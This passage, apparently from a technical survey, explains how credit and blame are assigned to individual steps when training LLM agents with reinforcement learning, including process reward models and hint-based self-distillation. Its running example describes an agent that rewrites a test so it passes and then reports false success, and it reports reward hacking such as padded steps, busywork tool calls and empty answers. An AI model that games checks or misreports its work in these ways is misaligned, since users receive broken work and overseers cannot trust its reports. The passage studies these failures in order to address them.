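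HCAPO has two weaknesses as a test of blame. Like the phrase-list method for ALFWorld, it multiplies the reward, so it can't distinguish between the steps of a failed episode when that reward is zero. An action can also score highly simply for being routine, because HCAPO compares it with the episode's other actions and not with its own probability before the outcome was known. *RELACE* (October 2026) describes a method that compares the same action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome.

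CRAFT uses the other attempts in the GRPO group. Meng and Chen (2026), in *CRAFT*, build on self-distillation, which trains a model to match the probabilities it gives itself when it sees extra information, such as a hint. For each token position, CRAFT averages the advantages of the other attempts, giving more weight to those whose token at that position the hinted model favours. It then subtracts the attempt's own advantage:

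$$\hat{C}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j A_j - A_i$$

The result is meant to estimate how much better attempt i would have gone if the agent had followed the hint at that point. This requires the attempts to be interchangeable at that point. Meng and Chen acknowledge that this is exactly true only at the start. By step 22 of the date fix, one attempt may be rewriting a test while another is still searching for the parser.

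Adding this credit to an existing self-distillation method raised a small model's ALFWorld score from 84.4% to 86.3%, and the full version of CRAFT scored 84.2% without it. But the formula is unreliable for assigning blame. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.375 and the weighted average of the others is 0.2, the credit is 0.575. Read literally, the published loss then makes the token the agent wrote more likely, even if that token belongs to the step that caused the failure.

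In his survey, Zhang recommends treating model-based substitutes as proxies unless researchers have calibrated them against actual reruns from restored states.

### When the episode can't be restored

A rerun is informative only if the restored episode matches the original. Coding tasks are among the easier ones to restore, because a developer can start a fresh container with the original code and repeat the agent's commands. Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action in a simulated shop and check that each result matches the original byte for byte, which is possible because the simulation is deterministic.

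A restored copy of an environment can behave differently from the original even when it appears perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies were identical, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five copies of each state all behaved the same way, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the problem. The copies had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position fixed the problem.

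The final score was the same in every case, and the experiment used a scripted agent, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not say how much such differences would affect a language model. They also found no published measurement of the rate of agreement with the original for any of the rerun methods they examined.

Outside a simulation, some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or misleading a customer, and a website may have changed since the agent visited it. Shah therefore excludes tools with real side effects. A developer can replace these tools with simulated versions, but the result then depends on how realistically the simulated customer or website responds.

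### Complaints that a success rate can't register

An honest summary at step 38 would not have fixed the dates, so a rerun would wrongly suggest that the complaint about the summary was unfounded.

Rerunning the episode could even credit the agent for rewriting the test at step 22. Suppose the scoring program runs only that test. Three of eight continuations might succeed from just before step 22 and all eight from just after it, for an estimated advantage of 0.625. Rewriting the test would then look like the best decision in the episode.

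Human ratings also differ from success rates on more ordinary steps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 12 people rate each action in 20 search episodes, then compared the ratings with Monte Carlo estimates from ten continuations per action. The estimates agreed with the human ratings about as well as a small judge model did, and less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with them about 80% of the time. Random error may explain part of the disagreement, but people may also object to a repeated search that wastes time without making a correct answer less likely.

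Shah's program accepts any outcome score between 0 and 1, so a developer could have a judge score whether each rerun's final report matches the test results. Reruns from just after the failed test run at step 31 would then show how often the agent admits the failure. Shah prefers scores based on fixed rules, because a judge adds errors of its own. Anyone can confirm the complaint about step 38 without a rerun by comparing the agent's report with the test output from step 31.

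## Scoring every step with a process reward model

Checking one step of the date fix with continuations could take more than 500 further steps, and the result would apply only to that episode. Developers can instead train a process reward model (PRM) once on many labelled steps, then use it to score the steps of new episodes without rerunning anything.

A process reward model (PRM) takes the task, the trajectory up to some step, and the step itself, and returns a number, often between 0 and 1. Like a judge that goes step by step, it usually scores each step without the later steps as input.

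The meaning of a PRM's score depends on its training labels. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct, and others estimate how likely the episode is to succeed after it. Only the first kind could penalize the summary at step 38 for being misleading.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers first developed PRMs for mathematics, where a step is a line of a solution. Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained theirs on human judgements of each line. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced these human labels. A model finishes the solution several times from a given line, and the line's label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. A judge can also label each step. According to the same survey, automatically generated labels can be worse than those from judges or people, but keeping only the labels on which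 several methods agree helps.

A coarser kind of continuation label gives a step a 1 if any of its continuations succeeds. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) used this rule with 16 continuations per step as a baseline in *AgentPRM*. Suppose a bad step in the date fix lowers the agent's chance of success from 3 in 8 to 1 in 8. At least one of 16 continuations will still succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.875¹⁶), so the bad step will usually get the same label as a good one.

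CUAStepBench has a human label for every step of its computer-use agent episodes, which span 177 applications. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses it to test its scorer.

### When a step is an action

Many agent actions are neither right nor wrong in the way a line of algebra is. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then presses "back", so the mistake does almost no harm. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal. Running the same search a fifth time is a valid action but gains nothing.

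Actions also change the world, sometimes irreversibly, which makes continuation labels hard to collect. The harm from a bad action can appear much later, as with the guess at step 6.

### Two models named AgentPRM

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) computes the label for an action from recorded attempts that took the same action after the same history. If six of ten such attempts succeeded, the label is about 0.6. Training cycles through collecting attempts, fitting the PRM to these labels, and training the policy to choose actions the PRM scores highly.

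After three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 88.1% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, up from 64.9% when it had only imitated examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models Choudhury tested with the same prompt and without further training, solved 76.1%. None of these baselines trained on outcome rewards alone with the same number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from scoring steps.

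The labels suit ALFWorld because its commands are short and attempts often overlap. Two attempts at the date fix would soon differ in some file or message, so most labels would be based on a single attempt and would just repeat its outcome.

Xi and colleagues' model, which has the same name, scores both promise and progress. Promise is the estimated chance of success after a step. Progress is the change in that estimate since the previous step:

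$$A_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.40 after step 5, 0.15 after step 6 and 0.15 after step 7. Steps 6 and 7 look equally bad if they are scored by promise alone. Progress is −0.25 for step 6 and zero for step 7, so only the guess in step 6 gets the blame. This should reduce what Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination.

The subtraction assumes, however, that the environment always responds to an action in the same way and that the PRM has the relevant facts. If the PRM doesn't detect that the guess is wrong, its estimate will stay high until the tests fail at step 31. The drop then appears at step 32, the first step for which the PRM has the test output, so the subtraction blames whatever the agent does there.

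Xi and colleagues mainly used their PRM to choose among candidate actions while an agent worked. On WebShop, with a 3-billion-parameter model and the widest search they tried, using the PRM gave 76.0% success, compared with 57.0% for a model that scores outcomes and 54.5% for one that scores promise alone. Their labels came from the recorded attempts, with each step's estimate adjusted towards the estimates for later steps. Continuation labels required 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and gave 70.5% success. But episodes lasted at most 6 rounds on WebShop and 20 in the other two environments, far fewer than in most software work.

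### Scoring steps against a rubric

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores steps using written criteria instead of a trained scorer. Before training starts, a language model writes a list of criteria for each type of task. Evidence criteria reward a step that reveals something useful, execution criteria reward a completed part of the task, and invalidity criteria penalize an action that the environment can't carry out. During training, the system checks each step and its result against this list without calling a judge.

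Part of the reward applies every time a step meets a criterion, and the rest, weighted 0.8 in the main setting, applies only the first time. Suppose the list for the date fix has four evidence criteria that split a budget of 1 equally, and one of them is finding the configured time zone. The first reading of the configuration file earns 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25, and each later reading still earns 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

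Process rewards help most when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO then has no successes to compare with the failures. With a small untrained model, 96.5% of sampled attempts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet people and a judge model found a useful signal, such as a valid action or some progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA scored 94.5% on ALFWorld and 83.8% on WebShop, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO. The gain is smaller against GraphGPO, which scored 93.3% and 80.3% by deriving step credit from how recorded attempts connect to successful ones. A list written in advance also covers only what its author expected. Rewriting a test is a valid action that the environment carries out without returning an error, so a list that didn't mention it would miss it.

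### Scores from the agent's own probabilities

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, take step scores from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. They compare the probability it gives an action with the probability that an earlier version of the model gives the same action:

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(a \mid s)}$$

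They call this score progress advantage, and the constant β sets its scale. If the trained model assigns a probability of 0.6 to reading the configuration and the earlier version assigned it 0.2, the score is log 3, or 1.10, with β = 1. If the probability of guessing fell from 0.4 to 0.1, guessing scores −1.39. Oh and colleagues prove that the score equals the true advantage when the trained model is optimal for its training objective, but nobody can check whether a public model meets that condition.

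In one test of the scores, an agent attempted each task eight times and the attempt with the best score was kept. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, the kept attempts succeeded 62.1% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for an average attempt and 54.9% for attempts chosen by the better of two trained PRMs. On the long Who&When logs, taking the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error worked about as well as a model trained specifically to find such errors.

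The accuracy of the scores depends on which earlier version of the model is used, and companies rarely release the right one. In a controlled test on a puzzle game, scores based on the true starting model identified a successful attempt every time, while scores based on a substitute beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

A more basic problem for critiques is that the score reflects what earlier training encouraged. If that training rewarded passing tests by any means, the trained model may rewrite tests more often than its predecessor, and step 22 would get a positive score for the habit the user complained about.

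### Scores in words

A numeric score doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to assess an action in prose. The model writes a short prediction of how the episode will go after the action, then explains whether the action was a good choice. Given a second prompt, the model rewrites the action using this assessment, and training makes the agent more likely to produce the rewritten version in the first place.

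Training improves the model's predictions without full reruns. After each real step, it moves the model's earlier prediction towards a combination of what just happened and the model's new prediction from that point.

On customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, a 7-billion-weight agent trained this way scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for GRPO and 0.31 for PPO, a method that trains a separate network to estimate expected rewards. The advantage was smaller with a 32-billion-weight model, which scored 0.56, compared with 0.49 for GRPO and 0.52 for PPO.

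When another model converted the written assessments into chances of success, they explained 33% of the variation in results on the shop tasks, slightly less than the 41% explained by a scorer trained to predict the result directly. The benefit seems to come from rewriting actions, since a version that sampled several actions and chose the one with the best written assessment, without rewriting any, scored only 0.29 with the smaller agent. A human critique that suggests a replacement action may offer the same benefit.

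### Adding judges' votes to the outcome

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, combine step scores with the outcome reward. As in OpenClaw-RL, a judge votes several times on each step, but here every vote is +1 or −1. The outcome O is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the reward for step i is

$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j}$$

S is a single vote, m is the number of votes, normally three, and λ is normally 1. For clear-cut votes, this gives:

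| Step | Outcome | Votes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step in a failed episode (31: ran all the tests) | −1 | +1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| Faulty step in a failed episode (22: rewrote a test) | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −2 |
| Sound step in a successful episode | +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 2 |
| Faulty step in a successful episode | +1 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 |

The formula distinguishes step 31 from step 22, which GRPO can't do. It also gives a sound step in a failed trajectory the same reward as a faulty step in a successful one.

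These rewards are converted to advantages by comparing them across attempts, and RLAnything compares steps that have the same number. But by step 31, the attempts may be doing different things. Suppose the three successful attempts at the date bug are writing accurate final reports at their step 31 and earn 2 each, while the four other failed attempts are searching files and earn −0.67 each. The mean is 0.42, so the full test run, with its reward of 0, gets an advantage of about −0.3. Training therefore discourages running the tests, even though all three votes approved of it. TRCA instead compares steps that agents took in similar situations, such as on the same type of web page.

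RLAnything also trains the judge, rewarding each vote by R × S. In a failed episode R can never be positive, so whenever votes on a step disagree, training favours the −1. For example, if two votes approve of running the tests and one objects, training favours the objection. This makes sense for a judge that should predict outcomes, but it discourages the judge from approving sound steps in failed episodes. Even so, the judge's overall accuracy on individual steps rose from 86.0% to 88.7% for computer use and from 47.0% to 52.4% in ALFWorld.

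The agent's success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks rose from 39.0% to 51.1% with a fixed judge, and to 55.6% when the judge was also trained. Adjusting task difficulty as well raised it to 60.2%.

### Three uses for a written critique

None of these scorers needs a human critique, but a developer could combine one with a PRM in three ways.

Once someone has assigned many critiques to steps, those assignments can serve as training labels for the PRM. It could then recognize a rewritten test in episodes that nobody has criticized. But a critique like the one about the date fix labels only a few of 40 steps, and the steps it doesn't mention can't be assumed to be good. Critics also complain about single steps more readily than they praise them, so a PRM trained only on the labelled steps might learn to score everything low. The PRM would also repeat any misattribution on every similar step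 in other episodes.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) comes fairly close to this use. It trains a model to evaluate responses and rewards it when its written critiques resemble those that people wrote. After about 70 training steps, this began to give a stable improvement over training on correct verdicts alone. However, the method doesn't assign critiques to an agent's steps.

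**As input.** The scorer can instead receive the critique along with each step. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) does something similar for coding agents, using a language model to turn the available information about a bug into criteria, each with a plain-English rule, a description of what the rule applies to, and a weight. The critique "You changed the tests" could become the rule "do not alter an existing test to make it pass", applied to test files. This preserves the critic's meaning, but the scorer, like a judge, has to interpret the remark correctly.

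**As words that a score helps to interpret.** Suppose the user had written only "the edit was wrong". This could mean the parser edit at step 14 or the test edit at step 22. A language model might estimate how well the remark fits each step, and a PRM could supply the prior, meaning how likely each step was to be faulty before anyone read the remark. Multiplying the two and dividing by the total gives each step's share:

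| Step | Fit with the words | Prior chance of fault | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14: edited the parser | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 22: rewrote a test | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 74% |

The critique's wording alone slightly favours step 14, but the prior moves most of the blame to step 22. This calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published method. It assumes that the critic meant exactly one of the two edits and that the PRM's scores behave like probabilities, which they often don't.

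A prior matters little when the wording is clear. If the user writes "you changed the tests", the fit might be 0.02 for step 14 and 0.95 for step 22. Even if the PRM wrongly favored step 14, with priors of 0.7 for step 14 and 0.2 for step 22, step 22 would still get 93% of the blame. With the vague remark, the same priors would put 81% of it on step 14. A PRM's mistakes therefore matter most when the critique is vague, because the wording does little to correct them.

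### Scores that go out of date

A PRM learns from the behaviour of one policy, and training then changes that policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the resulting error in two:

$$r - q^{\text{new}} = (r - q^{\text{old}}) + (q^{\text{old}} - q^{\text{new}})$$

Here r is the PRM's score, and q is the true chance of success for the old or new policy. Suppose the old agent succeeded 10% of the time after guessing a time zone, and the PRM learned this rate exactly. If the new agent investigates failed tests and recovers 60% of the time, the PRM's score is now 0.5 too low, although the PRM has not changed.

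PRMs also make errors on unfamiliar steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites results from the ProcessBench benchmark, where trained PRMs did worse than ordinary prompted language models on data unlike their training data. Choudhury limits the problem by keeping each new policy close to the previous one and retraining the PRM every round.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found that written feedback from a fixed model also became less useful as an agent improved, because the agent's mistakes became subtler. They train the feedback model alongside the agent, rewarding it when its advice leads to a better second attempt. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 77.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 70.6 for GRPO. But GRPO uses no written feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from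 keeping the feedback up to date.

A fixed scorer doesn't always fail. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reduced one scorer's output to two values, and it remained usable through 300 training steps. With the raw scores, the model's answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps.

### Agents that learn to please the scorer

The shrinking answers are a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. In one of Choudhury's training runs, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the PRM's scores kept rising. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data didn't expose the problem, because all their scores rose together.

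Some tricks exploit how a method counts steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple mathematics into many trivial steps to raise the share of correct steps. Under a different formula, the models put the whole solution into one step, because a single correct step earned a perfect score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one PRM gave high scores to empty or nonsensical answers, and the policy learned to produce them.

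Overestimates are especially harmful because training makes overrated actions more likely. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains this with the standard result that a policy maximizing the score r, with a penalty weighted by β for moving away from its starting point, multiplies each action's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If β is 0.1 and the PRM scores a bad action 0.3 too high, the odds of choosing that action become about 20 times what they should be (e³ ≈ 20). A scorer that overrates opening the configuration file could produce an agent that opens it before every edit and ignores its contents.

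Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed this kind of busywork in agents that edit film trailers. A judge scored every step, and at first the scores encouraged the agents to use their tools and look at the footage. Later the agents reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls, and their step scores kept rising while their finished trailers got worse.

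To fix this, they reduced the weight of the step scores to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 training updates. The table shows the final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine Cut is the longest type of task, at more than 60 steps per episode.

| Training signal | All tasks | Fine Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
| Outcome and step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 |

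With a constant weight, the agent scored 0.239 on Fine Cut but did worse than with outcome-only training on all three shorter task types. Step scores thus helped most in long episodes, where the outcome reward gives the least guidance, and early in training, before the agent had learned to exploit them.

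## Turning a placed critique into a weight update

When the critique of the date fix is placed well, with its complaints at steps 6, 22 and 38, a developer still has to decide how each complaint should change the weights. They can use it to give numerical scores to the words it criticizes, use it as a hint that shifts the model's own predictions, or train the model to write the complaint.

### Numbers on the criticized words

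*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) turns critiques of single responses into rewards for individual tokens. GPT-4o first reasons about a response, then writes a critique and quotes the phrases it praises or faults. An 8-billion-parameter model learns from these examples to produce the critique and quotations itself. During training, this model marks the phrases in each new response, and tokens in praised phrases get a reward of +1, tokens in faulted phrases get −1, and the rest get 0.

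Leaving out some refinements, the update is the same sum as in GRPO, with a separate reward δ for each token in place of the single advantage:

$$\sum_t \delta_t \nabla \log \pi(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

In the date fix, "You changed the tests" would put −1 on the lines at step 22 that rewrote the test. The complaint about the summary would put −1 on the sentence at step 38 that reported success, but an accurate list of changed files in the same step could go unpenalized, whereas a single score for step 38 would apply to both.

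This scheme handles omissions badly, because nobody can quote words that the agent didn't write. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's critique was that a summary left out a character's worry about having a manuscript rejected. The model then marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the faulty phrases, although neither phrase is the omission.

The method beat PPO trained on one score per response on summaries, Python problems and open-ended questions. The trained model solved 66.1% of the Python problems on average, compared with 62.5% for PPO. But when GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first, the model solved only 59.2%, so training on poorly chosen phrases can be worse than training on a single score.

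One comparison trained a model to summarize Reddit posts using feedback written by people. Its summaries scored 0.286 for overlap with human-written ones, compared with 0.291 when GPT-4o wrote the critiques and 0.262 with PPO. This is rare direct evidence that training can make use of written human feedback. However, each response was a short summary, so the comparison did not involve finding a fault in a long sequence of actions.

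The marking model is also unreliable on some tasks. On code, 84% of the tokens it marked as bad matched GPT-4o's labels. On open-ended questions, only 46% did, and it found just 22% of the bad tokens. Wang and colleagues argue that a missed fault only slows learning, while a wrong mark pushes the model in the wrong direction, so 46% is a poor result by their standard.

### The claim of nearly threefold credit

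Wang and colleagues also calculate that rewards on phrases give early mistakes nearly three times as much weight as a single reward at the end. PPO passes each reward back to earlier tokens at a discount, which they take to be 0.95 per token. A −1 at token k therefore reaches an earlier token t with a weight of 0.95^(k−t). If the same −1 arrives only at the last token, T, the weight is 0.95^(T−t). The ratio between them is

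$$\frac{0.95^{\,k-t}}{0.95^{\,T-t}} = 0.95^{-(T-k)}$$

For a mistake 20 tokens before the end, this is 0.95⁻²⁰, or about 2.8.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the discount. Without a discount, the ratio is 1. With a discount of 0.95 and a mistake 200 tokens before the end, it is about 28,500, which is implausible as a measure of how much more a critique teaches. The ratio mostly reflects how much the formula shrinks a late reward. GRPO has no such discount, so the threefold gain does not apply to it. The derivation also holds PPO's estimates of expected reward constant, but a well-trained estimate would drop soon after a mistake, which would restore some of the early signal.

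The measured benefit was much smaller. On the Reddit summaries, training converged 22% faster than with PPO.

A better argument for rewards on phrases is that they don't penalize text written after the mistake. The penalty does reach earlier text, but it shrinks with distance. A token 20 places before a faulted phrase gets 36% of the penalty, and one 100 places before it gets 0.6%. A penalty on the edit at step 22 would therefore hardly affect step 21.

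### A hint that shifts the predictions

Putting −1 on the step where the agent rewrote the test makes it less likely to do so again, but doesn't specify what to do instead. A hint can supply that information through self-distillation, which trains the model to predict the chosen step as if it had seen the hint.

Let p be the probability of each possible next token v without the hint, and q its probability with the hint. A common choice of loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

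$$D = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

Training sums D over the tokens of the chosen step only, then adjusts the weights to reduce that sum while holding q fixed.

Cursor's example of a call to a missing tool shows how this works. Suppose the agent calls find_file, which doesn't exist, when it should have called search_files. A third tool, read_file, exists but wouldn't help. The developer inserts a reminder that lists the available tools. For simplicity, treat each tool name as one token and use these invented probabilities:

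| Tool | Without the hint (p) | With the hint (q) | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_file | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.79 |
| search_files | 0.20 | 0.75 | +0.57 |
| read_file | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.22 |

The divergence is 0.70 log(0.70/0.05) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.75) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.20), or about 1.51. A language model gives each option a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities, and the loss pushes each score by

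$$p_v\left(D - \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\right)$$

Adding the full pushes to the scores would change the three probabilities to 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16. Real updates are much smaller but go in the same direction. Where the hint makes no difference, as with most punctuation, p equals q and the loss is zero. A hint can therefore pick out the important words within a step without anyone marking them.

Cursor uses this method in Composer 2.5, applying the loss only to the message it wants to correct and keeping the usual reward for the whole episode. It has used hints for problems ranging from coding style to communication with users, so a misleading summary would be a suitable target. Cursor gives no results for a version trained without the hints. It also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the previous version, so the model's overall improvement is weak evidence that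 this method works.

Hints also work well when the agent's mistake was failing to do something. For example, inserting "Read the configuration file before choosing a time zone" at step 6 directly raises the probability of reading the file, which the agent never did.

### Feedback on a whole attempt

Some methods avoid choosing a step. SDPO (Hübotter et al., 2026) shows the model feedback on a complete answer and distils the whole answer. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi et al., 2026) adapts SDPO to agents as a baseline. This baseline puts feedback about the whole episode at the start of the prompt and applies the loss to every action in the failed trajectory.

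Yeo and colleagues point out that the predictions of a model that has seen the hint are unreliable after the agent's mistake. The rest of the recording follows from that mistake, and a model with the hint would probably have avoided it and never reached those later situations. In the date fix, a hint to read the configuration file would still affect the loss at step 30, long after the agent should have read it.

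In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model instead answers a question, receives a critique from a judge, and writes a second answer with the critique in its context. Training then makes good second answers more likely when the model sees only the original question. The advantage of a second answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

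Suppose three of eight first answers are correct and, after the critiques, all eight second answers are. If training subtracted the average reward of the second answers, each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Subtracting the average reward of the first answers instead gives each second answer an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

The method beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. When Song and colleagues instead rewarded both answers in the usual way, the second answers improved because the model had learned to use a critique, but the first answers, written without one, hardly improved.

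This method doesn't require anyone to place the critique, because the model works out what to change when it tries again. But a second attempt at the date fix means running another long episode. Training would also reinforce everything in a successful second attempt, including steps unrelated to the critique. An honest summary would earn no extra credit unless the reward measured honesty.

### Safeguards against bad hints

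A hint can change a model's predictions drastically, and a poor hint may change them for no good reason. OpenClaw-RL, which takes its hints from the user's next message, guards against this. If there are several candidate hints, the system lists the model's four most likely tokens at each position, with and without each hint. It keeps the hint whose lists overlap most with the lists without a hint. It then applies the loss only to the four tokens that were most likely without the hint.

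The system also limits how much any one token can contribute. In the missing-tool example, the hint changes the log-probability of find_file by log(0.05/0.70) = −2.64. A limit of 1 reduces this change to −1, and weighting it by the original probability of 0.70 gives a contribution of −0.70. Finally, the system adds the GRPO loss, so the scores of steps without a useful hint also affect the update.

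Wang and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for OpenClaw-RL. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the agent took an average of 12.5 sessions to learn simulated users' preferences when the system selected hints by overlap. It took 16.1 sessions with randomly selected hints and 15.8 with no hints, so random selection gave no benefit. With a smaller model, applying the loss only to the token the agent had written, instead of to the four most likely tokens, raised the number of sessions from 10.3 to 31.0.

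The limit on log-probabilities also helped keep responses from growing too long. In an experiment with mathematical tools, half of the responses eventually hit the maximum length without this limit, compared with a fifth with it.

These safeguards favour small corrections over large ones. If the first token of "read the configuration" is not among the model's four most likely tokens at step 6, the loss can't train the model towards it. Selecting by overlap may also favour a vague hint that changes little over a specific hint to do something unusual.

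### HINT-SD: choosing the steps after a failure

HINT-SD is the most direct test of hints at selected steps. After a failed episode, a slowly updated copy of the agent's model reads the full trajectory, identifies up to three faulty steps and writes a one- or two-sentence correction for each. The model then predicts each of these steps with and without its correction, and training applies the reverse KL loss only to the tokens of those steps.

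In one example, an agent should book a flight and then buy insurance for it. At turn 4 the agent asks about the price but never books the flight. At turn 5 it tries to buy insurance with an invented booking number, and at turn 7 it requests an invoice with the same number. Feedback on the whole episode identifies the missing booking as the single cause. HINT-SD instead adds a correction at each of the three turns: make the booking, don't buy insurance with an invented number, and request the invoice only once a valid number exists.

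Yeo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for two benchmarks. BFCL v3 tests whether an agent calls the right functions over several turns of conversation. In AppWorld, an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps, such as playing a suitable playlist, and a program checks the final state of the apps. These are the average success rates over four attempts, in percent:

| Method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
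|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.94 | 5.98 |
| GRPO | 31.56 | 7.49 |
| SDPO: distil the whole trajectory | 30.78 | 9.74 |
| OpenClaw-RL: assess every step | 28.28 | 7.65 |
| HINT-SD: first faulty step only | 36.25 | 16.54 |
| HINT-SD: up to three steps | 41.88 | 18.46 |

The lead is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation below 1 point for every method. HINT-SD also beat GRPO with two other models, scoring 17.34% against 10.32% on one and 38.23% against 26.05% on the other. It was also faster than assessing every step of the trajectory, taking 37 seconds per training step compared with 85.

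However, the methods differ in more than where they put the hint. OpenClaw-RL's judge sees only what follows each action, while HINT-SD's model reads the whole episode, so HINT-SD's corrections may be better regardless of where they are placed. Training an agent with the same corrections attached to randomly chosen steps would have isolated the effect of placement, but Yeo and colleagues did not do this.

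A test without training isolated the effect of placement more closely. For each failed episode, the model wrote one hint and named one step. The agent then received the hint either at the start of a new attempt or just before the named step, after a replay of the earlier steps. Compared with runs without a hint, success on BFCL v3 rose by 2.68 percentage points when the hint was given at the start and by 8.67 points when it was given at the named step. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.44 and 2.16 points.

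The same hint was therefore more useful at the step it concerned. This may be partly because an agent that starts again can make a different mistake, to which the hint doesn't apply. Even at the named step, the hint rescued fewer than one in ten failed episodes beyond those that would have recovered anyway.

Yeo and colleagues checked the steps HINT-SD named by having GPT-5.4-mini independently pick out the faulty steps in 631 failed episodes. For explicit errors, such as a failed function call, 85.4% of HINT-SD's steps matched GPT-5.4-mini's choice exactly. For mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation, 57.4% did. Allowing for a difference of one step raised the figures to 92.6% and 85.1%.

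No people checked the steps, so these figures measure how closely two models agree, not whether either is right. A tolerance of one step is also loose for episodes where the average named step was the fifth. The guess about the time zone at step 6 is a reasoning mistake, and the models agreed less often on those.

In experiments by Yeo and colleagues, agents trained with better corrections succeeded more often. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the corrections, success rose to 48.59% on BFCL v3 and 20.81% on AppWorld. When they used the environment's raw output as the hint instead, success fell to 36.25% and 15.90%. A knowledgeable user might write better corrections than GPT-5.4-mini, but the experiments included no human critiques.

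### Why the loss can make the right action rarer

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show mathematically that a reverse KL update can make worse actions more likely even when the teacher, here the model with the hint, earns a higher reward than the student. They build on DAgger, an older method in which an expert demonstrates what to do in the situations the learner itself gets into.

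The three tools can illustrate the problem with different invented numbers. This time, the agent without the hint strongly prefers read_file, the valid tool that doesn't help:

| Tool | Without the hint | With the hint | After a reverse KL update |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_file (missing) | 30% | 5% | 17% |
| read_file (no help) | 69% | 75% | 83% |
| search_files (right) | 1% | 20% | 0.86% |

The hint makes the right tool 20 times as likely, but an update of the same size as before makes that tool slightly less likely. Reverse KL multiplies each option's push by its current probability, so an option at 1% gets almost no push. Most of the probability that find_file loses goes to read_file.

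Repeating the update at this position would eventually correct the problem, because the loss reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. But training usually moves on to new episodes after a few updates.

Agrawal and colleagues propose forward cross-entropy instead, which pushes each score by q − p. The right tool then gets a push of 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and its probability rises to 1.2%. They show that this loss guarantees steady improvement, and report better results than earlier self-distillation methods in science, mathematics and coding.

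HINT-SD's gains came from a reverse KL loss, so reverse KL can work without the guarantee. But the missing guarantee matters most for the habits that a critique is best at exposing. If an agent almost never reads the configuration, even a clear hint to do so may have little effect under reverse KL.

### When self-distillation did worse than GRPO

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding agent to repair code that wouldn't compile. With ordinary GRPO and partial credit for repairs that compiled but weren't correct, the agent correctly repaired only about 48% of 400 test cases.

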